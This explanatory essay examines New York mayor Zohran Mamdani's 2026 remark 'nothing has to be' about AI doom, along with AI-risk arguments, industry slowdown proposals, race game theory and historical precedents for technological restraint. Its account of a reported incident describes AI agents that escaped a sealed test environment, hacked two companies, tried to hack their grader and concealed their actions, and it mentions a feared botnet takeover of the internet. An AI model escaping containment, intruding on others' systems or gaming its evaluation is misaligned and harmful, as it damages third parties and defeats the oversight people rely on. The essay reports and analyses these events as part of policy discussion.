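# Zohran Mamdani's "nothing has to be": the New York mayor's call to push back against AI doom

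## Who is Zohran Mamdani, and why was AI doom in the news in autumn 2026?

Zohran Mamdani, a Democrat and democratic socialist, became mayor of New York City on January 1, 2026. That October, he urged people to fight back against gloom about artificial intelligence (AI), saying "Nothing has to be" and that there was too little regulation of the technology. Over the summer and early autumn, talk of AI doom, the expectation that AI will bring catastrophe, had moved from specialist circles to the front pages. The term covers several quite different catastrophes, so it matters which one a speaker means.

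### The mayor and his city

Mamdani was born in Kampala, Uganda, became a US citizen in 2018, and represented part of Queens in the New York State Assembly from 2021. On November 4, 2025, he was elected mayor with just under 51 percent of the vote, ahead of former governor Andrew Cuomo, who ran as an independent, and the Republican Curtis Sliwa. Mamdani is a democratic socialist. Democratic socialists want to use elections to create an economy that gives more weight to public services and workers and less to private wealth. Mamdani focuses mostly on the cost of living. In his inaugural address, printed in full in ABC News' *Transcript* (2026), he promised to freeze the rent in rent-stabilized apartments, make buses fast and free, and pay for universal child care by taxing the wealthiest.

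The address does not mention AI, but some of it bears on what he later said about AI. He told the crowd that others had advised him to lower expectations, and that he would not: "The only expectation I seek to reset is that of small expectations." He also told them that City Hall could not deliver on its own, so they would have to keep working after the election. *Zohran Mamdani*, a profile by Nagovitch and Doncel (2026) from his eighth month in office, describes the same optimism. He credited it to his parents, while some of his critics thought his constant smile was a performance.

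By the start of October, nine months into Mamdani's term, parts of his program were in place. bianet's *"Kazanamaz" denen seçimi aldı, şimdi kenti kazanıyor* (2026) lists a rent freeze for about one million households, an end to child care fees for 22,000 low-income families, and city-run grocery stores on the way.

A mayor of New York appoints the heads of most city agencies, proposes the budget, and signs or vetoes bills. The City Council, which has 51 members and is led by Speaker Julie Menin, writes local laws and adopts the budget, and can override a veto with a two-thirds vote. Voters separately elect a comptroller, who audits the agencies and oversees the city's finances. The agencies do the daily work. They include the Department of Education and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which writes and enforces many of the city's rules for business. Every year the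 mayor publishes figures on the agencies' performance. In *Mamdani's first report card is out*, Donaldson and McDonough (2026) reviewed the figures for fiscal year 2026. Mamdani's predecessor, Eric Adams, was mayor for the first half of that year.

The State of New York, whose legislature sits in Albany, ranks above all of these. The state decides which taxes the city may levy, and a state authority runs the buses, so the mayor cannot deliver free buses or a tax on the rich on his own. McDonough, Pretsky and Donaldson (2026), in *What Mamdani got*, counted both wins and losses after his first season of lobbying in Albany.

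### Three fears under one name

The most ordinary version of AI doom is mass unemployment. If a machine can do a person's work cheaply enough, employers will stop hiring the person. Programming is the usual example. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the few companies building frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to producing most of the code at major AI companies. That doesn't establish how many programmers those companies will still want, and the answer may be different for nurses or bus drivers.

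Another worry is that AI will concentrate wealth and power. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction the money is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described a handful of unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. The worry extends to governments. Semafor's summary of an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 listed repression by autocratic states among the dangers, along with individuals making biological weapons and AI itself seizing power.

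Neither mass unemployment nor concentrated power requires a machine to misbehave. An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still empty the offices and enrich a few shareholders. The fear that filled the news in September 2026 was a different one: that people would lose control of AI systems altogether, with human extinction as the worst case. Two texts give the reasoning in compact form. One is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the AI companies; the other is the case that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made some six weeks later. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

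1. AI is taking over the work of building AI. Each generation of models helps to make a better one, and progress speeds up. The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement.
2. People's ability to understand and test the models does not speed up to match.
3. Some of the resulting systems will pursue aims that nobody gave them. Researchers call such systems misaligned.
4. The harm a misaligned system can do grows with its abilities, and past some point people can no longer stop or correct it.
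5. Companies and countries may see all this coming, but each expects its rivals to carry on if it stops, so nobody slows down alone.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. On self-improvement, the employees wrote in July only that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research". By September Amodei was describing it as already under way. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He is in a position to know, but he also has a commercial interest in the claim.

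The best evidence for misaligned aims is an accident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed on July 21, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). To get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that act on a computer by themselves to reach a goal) escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei added that the agents had worked as a devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them.

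He conceded that the episode hurt nobody and cost little, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more skilled swarm behaving the same way might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The timeline is, in his own word, a worry rather than a measurement. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and nothing in the episode suggests that they sought power for its own sake. It does suggest that a system pursuing a trivial goal can break into other people's computers along the way.

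The argument most needs care where it moves from great ability to loss of control. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow there and a former Treasury official, says that once models become more capable than their makers, people have "by definition" lost the power to make them obey. This seems too quick. Shareholders control managers who know far more about the business than they do, as long as the managers want roughly the right things or can lose their jobs. Control over AI likewise depends largely on whether its aims go wrong and whether the off switch keeps working. Martin's account of OpenAI's agents concealing what they were doing is therefore more worrying than his definition.

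The companies' own staff vouch for the last step. It is also the step a government could most directly change, because a rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for being careful, at least within one country.

This argument does not make catastrophe certain, and believing in the danger is different from fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come whatever people do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", presumably because people who hold it stop trying to prevent anything. Yet in the same essay he described humanity's passage through the age of powerful AI as "inevitable". This is a milder version of the claim that companies will build and spread AI on its present course whatever voters or governments decide. Martin saw a similar "collective fatalism" across the industry, a belief that somebody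 will sooner or later invent whatever can be invented. Many people in the industry appear to reject fatalism about the outcome while still taking the technology's arrival for granted.

### The alarm, July to October 2026

The employees published their letter on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) noted 1,324 names by August 2. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown, in case one became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear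 chain reaction and wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone.

The public took notice on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward AI far beyond human ability. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon felt he had to say that this was no "marketing stunt". An employee who resigns has less to gain from such a stunt than an employer does. But Martin reported that Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, echoed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

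Amodei's essay followed on Saturday, September 12. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He did not mean a halt: companies would go on training models, but would take the time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. He had thought little of a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023, on the ground that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. Now they were worth studying, and an extra year or two could, he believed, greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three parts:

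- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

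Other AI leaders backed the essay within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times: the essay came out at 10 a.m., Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed it an hour later ("Dario is right"), Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, did so at 7 p.m. With the essay's author, they head the four leading American AI companies, which rarely agree on anything. But only the access for evaluators came with a commitment, from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. Hassabis endorsed the direction and left the details for later. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, pointed out that Anthropic was also a major customer of Musk's data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Altman did make a real sacrifice, saying that OpenAI would put off selling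 shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

Critics objected the same day. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the plan would concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic's hands. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he would regard the appeal as an election trick or "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to shut out its competitors. Sacks and others also pointed out that nobody in China was proposing to slow down. Amodei had already conceded part of this, writing that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. Karpf, writing from a very different political position, agreed with Amodei about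 the commercial race but doubted that the company winning it should set the pace for everyone.

Trump responded on Monday, September 14, with a burst of posts on his own social network, most of which appear in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He also claimed that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, that only China was happy about it, and that the one guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at a technology conference. Over the speakerphone, Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

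Trump's denial did not quite address what the AI executives had claimed. The post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) has robots marching into American cities, whereas Amodei had written about software agents taking over computers, after an incident in which they had taken over some. Trump did question the companies' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. That is a fair question, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge from Sacks, his own adviser, that the companies wanted regulation because they would profit from it. Trump's administration had also acted as if there were something to guard against. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and in the same series of posts Trump took credit for stopping the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

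New York's politicians also joined the debate. The City Council summoned OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing in September, and in October Mayor Mamdani called for people to push back against AI doom.

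## What did Mamdani say, and what did he mean?

Only four words of Mamdani's October remark, "Nothing has to be", are certainly his own. They are the only words in quotation marks in the headline of *Nothing has to be* (Collins, 2026), which appeared on the technology site TechRadar on the morning of October 20, 2026. The article reported that the mayor was telling citizens to "fight back against the AI doom and gloom", but that wording is TechRadar's. The line under the headline, that not enough is being done to regulate AI, is also a paraphrase, though it fits what he said on other occasions.

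"Doom and gloom" is an everyday expression for pessimism of any sort, whether a programmer's worry about work, a family's worry about the electric bill, or the fear of extinction. Anyone who thinks the mayor was dismissing Anthropic's warnings is relying on a headline writer's choice of words.

The phrase comes from TechRadar's report, and we can only infer where Mamdani said it. The most likely occasion is the People's AI Assembly, held on the evening of Monday, October 19, at Webster Hall, a Manhattan music venue. The hosts were the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and More Perfect Union, a pro-labor media organization. The actress Ilana Glazer interviewed Mamdani on stage, and regulation was one of the subjects. TechRadar's story appeared at 8:05 the next morning, New York time. But Mamdani may also have talked about AI elsewhere that week. On the afternoon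 of October 20, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) reported his new rule on customer-service chatbots.

### Alarm at City Hall

Five weeks earlier, another outlet had portrayed Mamdani as an AI doomsayer. *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026), published by Hell Gate, a staff-owned local news site, covered comments he made at City Hall on Monday, September 14. The headline quoted his words "incredibly alarming", but the word "doom" came from the outlet, as it did in the later coverage that had him leading the resistance to doom.

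Before September, Mamdani's position on AI was less clear. In July, McDonough (2026), in *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, described a mayor who avoided using AI himself while his government was starting to adopt it, and who faced demands both to use more of it and to restrain it. Then, in the same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Mamdani spoke two days after the essay appeared, on the same Monday that Donald Trump called the danger a hoax.

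According to a photo caption in WNYC's *City Hall News*, Mamdani was at City Hall that day to announce a lawsuit against a federal rule that could make green cards harder to get for immigrants who rely on public benefits. Reporters may have also asked him about AI while he was there, which would help explain why Edwards found him "not too specific" about how the city could act.

When Mamdani called the September news "incredibly alarming", he wasn't estimating how likely any outcome is. He may have been alarmed because extinction seems close, or because companies keep building something their own researchers call deadly, whether or not those researchers are right. His later remarks fit the second reason better. Still, he probably didn't think the news was a marketing stunt, since he could easily have called it one and it would be hard to find a stunt incredibly alarming.

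### The evening at Webster Hall

The audience at the assembly already saw AI as a problem. *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026), Gizmodo's report from the event, describes a line around the block that included students with signs against data centers, parents of schoolchildren, and even some employees of the companies that sell the technology. The organizers opened with a video of technology executives, and the crowd booed them, Elon Musk most loudly. If Mamdani said "nothing has to be" at this assembly, the audience is some evidence of what he meant. People who had queued with protest signs are more likely to take the phrase to mean that protest could work than to hear it as reassurance about the technology, as investors might.

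Yildirim's quotes from the interview suggest the same thing. Mamdani described the city's AI policy as a response to "a complete abdication of federal law". He complained that people so often discuss AI nationally as "an arms race with China" that "any of the humanistic concern gets pushed aside". He wanted to think about what would follow the Trump administration, and to have a different way of talking about AI, with more accountability.

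The arms race is one of the most common reasons the industry gives for assuming that AI will arrive on its present course regardless, an assumption we can call the inevitability claim. The argument is that if China will build it anyway, American voters have little left to choose. Mamdani objected to the priorities in this argument more than he refuted it. His dislike of the language of a race doesn't show that there is no race, or that losing it would be harmless.

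Mamdani's argument about the law was stronger. He said the city's own measures, including one on undisclosed AI in property listings and a temporary ban on chatbots for younger pupils, proved that current laws can hold AI companies accountable. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, whom Mamdani had picked to lead the city's Economic Development Board, made a similar argument from the same stage. AI companies had been asking for antitrust exemptions so they could coordinate on slowing down and making their models safer. Khan said no company needs an exemption to stop its products from hacking other governments.

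By too little regulation, Mamdani seems to have meant partly that Washington does not use the powers it has, which is a problem of will more than of missing statutes. "Proved" is too strong, though. A city that makes real estate agents disclose their use of AI has shown that it can police a business that uses the technology. That rule is little help in judging whether anyone can police the training of a frontier model under existing law.

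*Press Archives*, the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, includes a line from the magazine Coda Story in which the crowd laughs at the mayor's jokes and cheers Khan. That describes a friendly crowd enjoying a popular speaker, but it is little guide to what anyone thought of the phrase itself.

### "Our risk, their reward"

Two weeks later, Mamdani set out his general view of AI more fully in a City Hall interview with Katie Drummond, the global editorial director of WIRED. The magazine published it on November 3, the day of the midterm elections. *Our Risk, Their Reward* (MacFie, 2026) summarizes the conversation, and its title is Mamdani's description of how politicians had governed AI for the last few years. He used the phrase while explaining the opposition to data centers, which gave him "a real sense of hope" because it crossed party lines. He also accused technology companies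 of treating students as "guinea pigs".

Mamdani's complaint is about who makes the decisions and who is harmed by them. The public bears the harm, whether higher electricity rates or something worse, while the companies keep the profits. This complaint doesn't depend on how powerful AI is. It would apply equally to a utility bill and to a swarm of AI agents that escaped from a laboratory. Coxon made much the same complaint about his former employers, but with more at stake.

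Mamdani added that the public cannot weigh the risk against the reward, because the companies disclose so little about their energy use. He thought this was deliberate. He said that without the figures it was almost impossible to work out "how much this query is actually costing us as a society".

He also told Drummond that there was an attempt to present AI as "mythical" or "divine", so complicated that the only rational response was to trust the people who made it. He had made a similar point at Webster Hall, where he argued that students need some fluency in AI because people otherwise treat it as "almost divine" and forget that it is a technology with a "lineage", which they can understand. He told Drummond that the companies' attitude was like Facebook's argument in 2008 that it should be able to regulate itself, and said he did not trust "the Sam Altmans of the world".

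The comparison with Facebook only partly fits, because the September appeals for outside scrutiny were very different from asking to be left alone. But the companies had committed to little beyond letting evaluators in, and a skeptic could fairly say they were still asking the public to trust them on everything else.

Another difficulty with the idea that people can understand AI is that even the makers of a large model poorly understand how it arrives at a particular action. The fear of losing control rests largely on that. Anyone can learn where a chatbot came from, whose writing its makers trained it on and who profits from it. This is presumably what Mamdani meant by lineage, and it is a good answer to the mystique. But knowing all of this history would not help someone predict what a misaligned system would do.

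Mamdani also saw "far too many similarities" between the housing bubble and the position of AI. When Drummond asked whether he worried that AI was a bubble and that it would pop, he answered yes to both. A person can consistently fear both overwhelmingly powerful machines and a bubble, in which investors pay more for something than it will ever earn them. Railways transformed whole countries and still ruined many people who had bought railway shares. In the housing crash, families who had seen little of the profit lost their homes, which is probably why it came to mind for Mamdani, who had just complained about other people's rewards.

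### Exaggerated, or avoidable?

Mamdani's "nothing has to be" could mean that the dangers of AI are exaggerated and people should cheer up, or that the dangers are real but not inevitable.

The wording favors the second reading. Saying that something doesn't have to happen leaves open how likely it is. A doctor who tells a smoker that lung cancer is not inevitable is usually trying to get the patient to stop smoking, not playing down the disease. The phrase sounds unfinished, and Mamdani may have gone on to say that nothing has to be "this way", or "inevitable", but the natural endings leave the meaning much the same.

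His complaint about regulation also suggests that he takes the dangers seriously, since someone who thought them overblown would have little reason to want more rules against them. Mamdani was alarmed by the news. Trump, responding to it the same day, thought the dangers overblown and saw no need for any such rules.

The best evidence for the first reading is his talk of myth, divinity and the bubble. Someone who believes that companies exaggerate the power of their product may well believe that stories of extinction are part of the exaggeration. Some of Mamdani's allies hold a similar view. The AI Now Institute says its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". But even this view concerns only extinction and doesn't dismiss AI's other dangers. Mamdani himself objected to using AI's mystery as a reason to trust its makers,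 and he could object to that just as strongly if the technology were as dangerous as Amodei fears.

So the second reading is the better one, with a reservation about which dangers he accepts. The worries he spelled out were about electricity bills, schoolchildren, a financial crash and private companies profiting at public risk. In late October, Short (2026), in *Mamdani's Embrace of In-House Tech Has Little Room for AI*, reported that his administration's fear of job losses was part of the reason the city's effort to build its own technology made so little use of AI. The nearest he came to the fear of losing control was the phrase "incredibly alarming". That phrase and his remarks about myth are too little to show whether he believes in or rejects the risk of human extinction.

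Mamdani's politics could easily accommodate the fear that AI could cause human extinction. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that the campaign for AI safety is fundamentally another fight against corporate power. The writer, who managed Mamdani's general election campaign and now advises a group called Guardrails Alliance, posted it on November 14 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the risks of AI. The writer argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce the AI companies' profits, so the companies will resist it, as they will resist rules about jobs or about chatbots in schools. Mamdani need not share this view, but it shows that a person can thoroughly distrust the AI companies and still believe their worst warnings.

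Mamdani differs most clearly from the companies over whether powerful AI is inevitable. Amodei could have said "nothing has to be" about catastrophe, but not about the arrival of powerful AI. Mamdani's complaints about the arms race and about trusting the makers call that inevitability into question. If he meant the phrase literally, it applies to the arrival of the technology as well as to the disasters that might follow.

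## Is the course of AI still open?

People who think powerful AI will arrive whatever voters do usually argue that it will be worth an enormous amount to whoever has it. In their view, a company or country that holds back only lets a rival get it first, and nobody has the power to restrain all of them at once. They conclude that the only open questions are when it will arrive and who will own it.

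### The case for inevitability

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends the inevitability claim more bluntly than almost any other work. Its argument is serious, although the writers' company, Mechanize, aims to automate the entire economy and the paper ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will reach the valley floor. Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear once the conditions are right, whoever is working on them. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminum. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. When the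 Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a society that had developed separately for more than 10,000 years yet also had irrigation, street grids, currency and a standing army.

This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal changes little, but weaker evidence about organized refusal, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. So Barnett and colleagues also list failed attempts at prevention. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

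They argue that nuclear power and human cloning only look like exceptions. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead. Cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence. In their view, restraint fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can supply, and AI is the clearest case yet.

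The rule is plausible, but they also concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, even if no government can do without it forever. That is a large concession. Dario Amodei asked for a delay in September, hoping for an extra year or two of safety research. Someone could accept the whole picture of the stream and still think that when the technology arrives matters more than anything else in politics.

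Politicians usually mean something more modest. In a June 2026 video, Mamdani's predecessor, Eric Adams, said "AI is not going away folks" and accused "affluent voices on the far left" of being driven by fear. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer of the city, told McDonough that AI was infrastructure and was going to stay. They are surely right about the chatbots people already use, but that doesn't establish that companies will build machines that can replace their own researchers, or how soon.

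Vital City's *A New Manhattan Project*, an essay from the weeks when Mamdani was mayor-elect, accepts AI's inevitability only as a premise. The writer asks whether it wouldn't then be better for AI's makers to live in New York, ride the subway and pay taxes that could fund child care. The writer regrets that the city's left drove away Amazon's planned second headquarters in 2019, since New York's unions and politicians could have put pressure on the company there. This is a reasonable argument for local influence, but it fits awkwardly with the premise, because if it matters so much where engineers live, a good part of AI's course is still open even if AI is sure to arrive.

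### Two companies and a penalty

The step about rivals uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In July Axios described the AI companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves everyone worse off. Katja Grace (2022) gave a numerical example in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Suppose companies A and B can each race or wait. A company loses one unit by racing, but if its rival waits, it takes all ten of the rival's units. The table gives A's result first, then B's. The penalty column adds a fine of 12 to Grace's figures.

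| Choices | Plain race | With an enforced penalty of 12 | With a 50% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A races, B waits | 9, −10 | −3, −10 | −1, −10 |
| A waits, B races | −10, 9 | −10, −3 | −10, −1 |
| Both race | −1, −1 | −13, −13 | −6, −6 |

In the plain race, A does better by racing whatever it expects B to do. If it expects B to wait, A gets nine by racing and zero by waiting. If it expects B to race, A loses one by racing and ten by waiting. The same holds for B, so both race and each loses one, when both could have had zero by waiting. A promise to wait wouldn't help much, since each company would gain by breaking it.

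Suppose a government reliably detects racing and fines any company that does it 12 units. If B waits, the fine turns A's gain of nine from racing into a loss of three. If B races, A loses 13 by racing too and ten by waiting. A therefore does better by waiting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Any fine above nine units has this effect, and if it works, no company has to pay it.

The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. A regulator who catches only half of the offenders needs a fine above 18 to get the same result. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the same remedy to the original prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners can betray the other. Betrayal saves a prisoner one year in jail whatever the other does, so adding a penalty of more than a year for betrayal makes staying silent the better choice.

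The race described so far harms only the loser. Grace's more realistic version adds a chance that building AI destroys everything, in which case both companies lose ten. If that chance is 50 percent, A does better to wait when B waits and to race when B races. Each company wants to do what the other does, so if they can trust each other, they may not need a fine.

More generally, if the chance of ruin is *p*, a company that races alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*, and one that races against another racer has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*. If *p* is below 45 percent, each company races whatever the other does. Between 45 and 90 percent, each races only if it expects the other to race. Above 90 percent, neither races.

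Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and extinction would obviously be a greater loss than ten times a research budget. If ruin means losing 1,000 units instead of ten, a company whose rival is waiting will also prefer to wait once the chance of ruin reaches about one percent. But the 90 percent threshold does not change, because a company whose rival is already racing faces the ruin in any case and may as well try to win. People can therefore be terrified of the technology and still race to build it, which looks a lot like what the AI companies describe.

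All this assumes that a company counts the whole disaster as its own loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each company risks only its own winnings. Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each, and two that always cut corners can expect 68, before allowing for the risk of losing everything. Playing safe gives the pair a higher expected score only once that risk passes about 13 percent. A company that bears so little of the harm will accept more danger than the public would, which is Mamdani's complaint about "our risk, their reward."

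Companies can sometimes slow down without a fine. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms developing AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one stable outcome, where neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone, the firm behind always races, while the leader runs a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or the rival catches up. Such pauses are more likely when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient. But under some assumptions about how heavily firms discount the future, permanent racing is the only stable outcome when both start level with the safety research, so voluntary restraint cannot be relied on in this model.

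### Who steers technology?

The argument made by Barnett and his colleagues belongs to an old debate about technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a careful version of determinism in a 1967 essay, *Do Machines Make History?* Like them, he pointed to simultaneous discoveries, and he thought that inventions come in a rough order. But he also thought that determinism best describes a particular period, when markets have released technical change and the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. On his account, technology may seem to follow its own laws because government is too weak to guide it, and people can repair that weakness.

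In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people often settle political questions through the design of things. His best-known example was the bridges over Long Island's parkways. He argued that Robert Moses, who oversaw much of New York's public construction, had them made too low for buses to keep out poor people and Black people who had no cars. Later historians have disputed that motive. Winner also thought that some technologies require a particular form of government. He believed, for example, that a country with atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command. Frontier AI could be similar. If only a tightly guarded organization can handle it safely, a society that chooses to have it must also accept a good deal of concentrated power.

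In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the most powerful people choose the direction of technology, usually one that suits them. Factory machinery made Britain much more productive for decades before ordinary workers' wages rose much, and in their account, spreading the gains took unions and political reform. By the same reasoning, AI companies could build tools that make workers more useful or systems that replace them, and taxes, laws and organized workers can influence which they build.

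Barnett and colleagues say this choice is an illusion. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no one there. In their view, full automation will win because it scales. That is a real advantage, but whether it is decisive depends on what a robot costs, who pays when it breaks something, and what the law lets it do, and people decide the last two. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that society can speed up some technologies relative to others without stopping technology in general. Karpf, who thinks that technology develops where the money is, points out that regulation rewards some uses and punishes others, so "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable."

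The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, are the usual symbol of futile resistance. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* presents them as skilled workers who objected to who controlled the terms of the change rather than to the machines. They lost, but few of them could vote, and the government sent soldiers against them and hanged some, so their defeat supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view at least as well as the determinists'.

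### What people have held back before

Grace answers the determinists with a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution, including nuclear power, gene drives, geoengineering and human cloning. She offers these examples as guesses and doesn't study them as cases. The list also includes a vaccine against strep A, an infection that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s. This shows how long a government can delay something useful, and how much harm the delay can do. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat every force as either zero or infinite, so they count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

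Gene splicing is a good test because scientists deliberately paused some of the work for safety. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case a modified bacterium spread disease. Their colleagues largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules. The following year the National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. As the experiments proved safer than many had feared, the agency relaxed the guidelines, and a large industry developed.

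Residents also had a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of this research at Harvard and MIT for several months. A board of local citizens then studied the question and recommended allowing the research with extra precautions.

Scientists can pause a promising technology and start it again. But most of those who did so worked in universities and relied on public grants, which gave the government an easy way to enforce its rules. They also had little money at stake in an early start. In AI, private companies do the leading work. Axios reported in July that about 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI, with a record third of American wealth in the same shares. A regulator who slows AI down will therefore face objections from many people worried about their pensions.

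Gene splicing also involved little military rivalry, so nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint. Barnett and his colleagues count them as a failure, since many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. But although governments failed to prevent the bomb, they were fairly successful at containing it. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade, and even now only nine do.

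When Anthropic called in June 2026 for a way to slow or pause AI worldwide, it named the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the main agreement in 1987. Within four years they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors in to check. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

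Here two enemies gave up weapons of obvious military value and kept to the deal for decades. But both had other nuclear weapons to fall back on, and Barnett and his colleagues make the same point about alternatives to nuclear power. Inspectors could also count missiles and watch them being cut up. They could easily find a large data center, but they would have trouble telling from outside whether its computers were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so a deal on AI would need some way to check what the computers were doing.

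### Six weeks, or two to three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. The delay, which no accident had prompted, would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and guard it better against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

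In the simple race shown in the payoff table, no company would pause. Perhaps Anthropic is behaving like the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which can stop for a while. Two commenters on StanislavKrym's post, neither with inside knowledge, discussed a less flattering explanation. One suggested that the company may have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages anyway. The other replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

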